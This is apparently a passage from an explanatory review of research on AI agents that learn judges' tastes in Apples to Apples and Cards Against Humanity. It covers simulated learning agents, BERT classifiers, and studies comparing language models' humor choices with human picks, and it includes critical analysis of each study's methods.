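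The experiment consisted of 22 sets of 100 games, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 players and a target of 5, 7 or 10 points. Half the players in every game were learning agents and half played random cards, so the learning agents together would win 50% of rounds by chance. They won between 59.40% and 68.14% of rounds. The lowest share was for two Comedians playing two random agents to 5 points, but the Comedians still won 75% of those games. The highest was for five learning agents playing five random ones to 10 points.

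These percentages understate how well the agents did with judges whose preferences could be learned. Random agents judge half the rounds. If they also pick winners at random, the other players can't predict their choices. With ten players, the five learning agents would then win 5/9 of those rounds, or 56%, because they play five of the nine cards. To reach 68.14% overall, they must have won about 81% of the rounds that a learning agent judged, where chance would give them 44%.

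That is close to the best possible result. A player who knows the judge's taste perfectly and plays the best of seven fresh cards is in effect entering seven cards to a random player's one, so four such players would beat five random ones 28/33 of the time, or 85%. The agents had more room for improvement in smaller games. In a four-player set where they won 61.12% overall, they would by the same reasoning have won about 56% of the rounds judged by a learning agent, compared with 33% by chance and 78% with perfect knowledge.

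### Did the agents learn, or did they already agree?

Each agent begins by assuming that every other player shares its own taste. If all the learning agents in a game are Comedians, this assumption is right, so they could win many rounds without learning anything.

De Leon and colleagues' best evidence that the agents learn is a set of games with one Literalist, one Contrarian and one Comedian. The Literalist and the Contrarian have opposite slopes, so each starts by expecting the other to like exactly the cards that the other dislikes most. The learning agents still had high win rates, which would be hard to explain unless they had corrected at least some of these mistakes.

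An earlier version of the program offers weaker evidence. It reset its agents' models after every game, and the agents won less than half of the rounds and sometimes less than 40% of the games. Keeping the models between games raised the agents' share of the rounds by around 10% to 15%. But De Leon and colleagues saw this before they added the losing cards, so it doesn't show how the final program would do with resets.

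The poor results with resets also suggest a problem in how the program learns. Agents with the same taste should do best right after a reset, when their models of each other are perfect. But the program replaces the starting model with the lines it fits to the judge's picks, instead of moving gradually from one to the other as shrinkage would. Games lasted about 11 to 49 rounds on average, so each judge made only a handful of picks, far too few to estimate 300 slopes. An agent could therefore replace a perfect model of a judge with a very bad one.

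This may be why the two Comedians had the lowest win rate, even though they started with perfect models of each other. Running the same games with learning switched off would settle the question. If the agents won just as often, shared taste would explain the results. If they won less often in mixed games and more often in games between Comedians, the program would be learning but giving too little weight to its starting assumption.

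The experiment also shows little about how well an agent could learn a judge's taste in one evening. The agents kept their models for all 100 games in a set, so every judge made more than a hundred picks. The judges' tastes never changed, and none of the judges was human. De Leon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the agents would do against people, or whether anyone else finds the Comedian funny.

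### Sorting judges into types

A program that allows only a few types of judge should need fewer picks, as in the example with the humorous and literal judges. *Adapting BERT for ‘Apples to Apples’ Gameplay* (Cherniwchan, Countaway and colleagues, 2025) tries this approach with four BERT language models, which are small by current standards. One measures how closely two words are related, and the others detect sentiment, irony and puns. The researchers trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on about 800 pairs of cards that they had labelled by hand. The four models gave five types of judge, because a judge could favour either positive or negative sentiment.

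The program uses a *naive Bayes* classifier to infer a judge's type. It rates the winning pair of cards for association, positive sentiment, negative sentiment, irony and puns, then applies Bayes' rule, treating the five ratings as independent evidence. It identified the right type about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five types. Cherniwchan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to training on single pairs of cards, whose ratings vary a lot even when the same judge picks them. They suggest training on totals from several rounds. That would help only if single rounds contain some evidence of the judge's type, which is uncertain because the result was so close to chance.

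The researchers also compared the models' choices with one person's. They dealt 48 hands of seven cards, and a human tester picked the card that best suited each type of judge. Each model then chose from the same hands. Agreement ranged from 10% for irony to 35% for negative sentiment, compared with 14% expected from random choice. This tests whether a model's idea of an ironic card, for example, matches one person's, but not whether real judges fall into these types.

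### How much the hand matters

Cherniwchan and colleagues then had the models play each other. In one test of 1,000 rounds, the judges were similar models without the fine-tuning. In a control test of 500 rounds, each judge was an exact copy of one of the players, so that player had perfect information about the judge's taste. Even then, no player got more than 44% of its wins from rounds judged by its own copy.

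That figure is a share of wins, so it doesn't directly show how often a player won. The table converts the published figures into win rates, assuming that each type judged equally often and that judges didn't play in their own rounds. It also gives the number of hands on which the fine-tuned models agreed with the human tester:

| Type | Agreed with tester, out of 48 | Rounds won, similar judge | Rounds won, identical judge |
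|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 14 | 20% | 25% |
| Positive sentiment | 11 | 15% | 26% |
| Negative sentiment | 17 | 12% | 26% |
| Irony | 5 | 9% | 12% |
| Puns | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Chance | 7 | 10% | 11% |

Players with perfect knowledge of the judge won only about a quarter of the rounds for the first three types, and that knowledge made almost no difference for irony and puns. Cherniwchan and colleagues attribute this to the cards players are dealt, because a player without a suitable card can't win, however well they know the judge, and draws only one new card per round. The researchers add that truly ironic or punning pairs are rare, so those two models choose almost at random.

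I doubt rarity is the whole explanation. The player and the judge use the same scores, so the player should have an advantage even if the scores are meaningless. With seven fresh cards, a player who chose by the judge's scores would beat eight rivals who chose by unrelated scores 7/15 of the time (47%).

The more likely problem is that these players use up their good cards. Each one plays to its own taste, whoever is judging. If a model's scores depend mostly on the noun, it plays its best cards first, and the six it keeps are soon all poor. After that, its best card is nearly always the one it has just drawn, which is no better than a random card.

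A human player can avoid this by holding a good joke until someone who likes jokes is judging. The calculation at the start of this section covers only the current round, so it leaves out the value of saving a card. If two cards have nearly the same chance of winning, it is better to play the one that would be less useful with the next few judges.

Dalal, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *An N-Gram Framework for Sentiment and Emotion-Aware Word Association Games*, estimate a person's general mood from ten of their tweets and favour nouns that suit it. For someone with a positive profile, such as Taylor Swift, the program tends to match cheerful adjectives with cheerful nouns. It doesn't need or learn from the person's choices in the game. The researchers scored it against 60 examples they had written themselves, so they didn't test whether the people whose tweets it used would have liked the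 cards.

### Predicting what people find funny

The largest records of people's choices come from a similar game, Cards Against Humanity. The judge reads out a prompt, usually a sentence with a blank, and picks the funniest card to fill it. Many of the cards are deliberately offensive. The makers run a website where a visitor sees one prompt and ten cards and picks the funniest. No other players choose the cards to suit the visitor, so a card's win rate is easier to interpret than it would be in Apples to Apples.

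*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) was the first large study of these records, with nearly 300,000 rounds. The records didn't identify the players, so the researchers could only fit models pooled across players. Their main classifier predicted 20.4% of the picks, compared with 10% for guessing. But choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds did slightly better, at 20.7%. The classifier's accuracy fell to 14.6% on cards that were new to it.

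The prompt hardly mattered to these predictions, since a version of the classifier given only the response cards did as well as the one given everything. People do consider the prompt, though. For example, "Dying" won more often than usual as an answer to "What makes life worth living?" The data were probably too sparse for the models to learn such combinations, as 77% of the pairings that had won at least once had won exactly once.

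*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, which can read the prompt and the card together, on 4,947 rounds from more recent records. Each model saw every round twice, with the cards in a different order. DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human pick in 13% to 18% of rounds, with Claude the highest. Choosing the most popular card would have matched 19.1%, and a conventional machine-learning model trained on people's choices matched 19.8%.

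These results don't measure how well language models can predict a judge. The instructions asked for the "single funniest white card" without mentioning the person who had made the choice, and the models had no access to that person's earlier picks. Their answers therefore reflect their own taste, or at least what they produce when asked for it. The popularity method had the advantage of using the results of tens of thousands of other rounds.

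The models' taste differed from people's in consistent ways. Pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, and the models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with people. All except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodily functions much more often than people did, and all five chose fewer cards about politics or identity. The order of the cards also affected their choices. DeepSeek favoured the third position and Grok the last.

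Fettach and colleagues fitted a logit model to each language model's picks, using only the cards' topics and positions. The fitted models predicted 36% of Grok's picks and 35% of DeepSeek's, but only 17% of GPT-5.2's. A program that does well with an artificial judge may therefore do much worse with a human one.

It isn't clear how high a score is possible with people, because each round records one person's choice, made once, and nobody knows how often that person would choose the same card again. The newer records identify the player in about half the rounds, so researchers could use them to test whether showing a language model someone's earlier picks helps it predict the next one.

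### Showing a language model the judge's picks

In *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, Winter and Lakhany (2026) ran a test of this kind with GPT-4o as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 trying to predict its picks. They used the family edition because the original's offensive cards could make the models refuse to answer. Each round had a prompt and only two cards to choose from.

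Since language models tend to agree with each other, Claude could have scored well just by choosing its own favourites. Winter and Lakhany removed this advantage in three steps:

1. They asked both models for their own choice in every possible round, with the two cards in both orders, and discarded rounds where the order changed the answer.
2. They kept only the rounds where the two models chose different cards.
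3. They repeated the questions until no more answers changed, discarding any round where either model had wavered.

This left 244 rounds. They set aside 97 as examples of the judge's picks and used the other 147 to test Claude with increasing amounts of information:

| What Claude was told | Picks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Choose the funnier card | 0.7% |
| Choose the card a judge would prefer | 19.0% |
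| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| The judge's 97 earlier picks | 72.8% |
| The same picks, with the judge's reasons | 82.3% |

The first figure is close to zero by design. Telling Claude to think about a judge, or naming the judge, moved it some way from its own taste, but it still scored well below the 50% expected by chance. Showing it the judge's earlier picks made by far the biggest difference. Adding the judge's reasons corrected 24 wrong answers but made 10 right ones wrong. Winter and Lakhany suggest that a stated reason, such as a liking for absurdity, is easier to apply to a new prompt than a list of winners.

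There are two simpler explanations for the jump to 72.8%. The first is that Claude learned to reverse its own choices. The judge had picked the card Claude liked less in all 97 examples and all 147 test rounds, so Claude could score nearly 100% by always choosing the card it found less funny, without knowing anything else about GPT-4o.

The second possibility is that Claude remembered which cards had won. The experiment used only 32 response cards, so each appeared about six times in the examples. A player could tally how often GPT-4o had picked each card and choose the one with the better record. This tally would be a kind of preference model, but it would be useless for a card the judge had never seen.

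Testing Claude on new cards would rule out the tally as an explanation. Including rounds where the two models agree would rule out the reversal, because a player that reversed its own taste would get all of those rounds wrong. Including them would also show whether the judge's history improves prediction overall. The experiment used fewer than one in twenty of the possible rounds, and Claude might have done well in many of the others by following its own taste.

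Winter and Lakhany propose repeating the experiment with several judges, to check that Claude's predictions change with the judge. GPT-4o's choices were unusually easy to learn because they kept only rounds where it always gave the same answer. A human judge is less consistent and won't make 97 picks in an evening, but often explains a choice to the players. The last row of results suggests that a player would benefit from listening to these explanations.

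### Trials with human judges

Bridgewater College's *Summer Research Suggests Humans Still Beat AI at Party Games* describes a project in which Sam Hamilton and Acen Hite gave language models a record of human judges' past decisions. In the summer of 2026, they recruited people to play Apples to Apples against ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They recorded the players' decisions, gave this record to the three systems, and had people play against them again. Claude improved, but ChatGPT and Gemini got worse.

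The two researchers call the results inconclusive, and Bridgewater College gives no win rates or numbers of games. With a few games per system, luck in the deal could easily make one system look better and two look worse. Hamilton thinks language models can't yet adapt to an opponent and a situation as people do, but this experiment is too small to show that. He says the experiment needs to be repeated on a larger scale under more controlled conditions.

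The human players also began to cooperate against the AI systems. They played cards they thought an AI wouldn't choose and cheered whenever a human won. If the judges joined in, their picks depended partly on who they thought had played each card. A system that used those picks to learn what the judges found funny would then have been learning, in part, what made them think a human had played a card.
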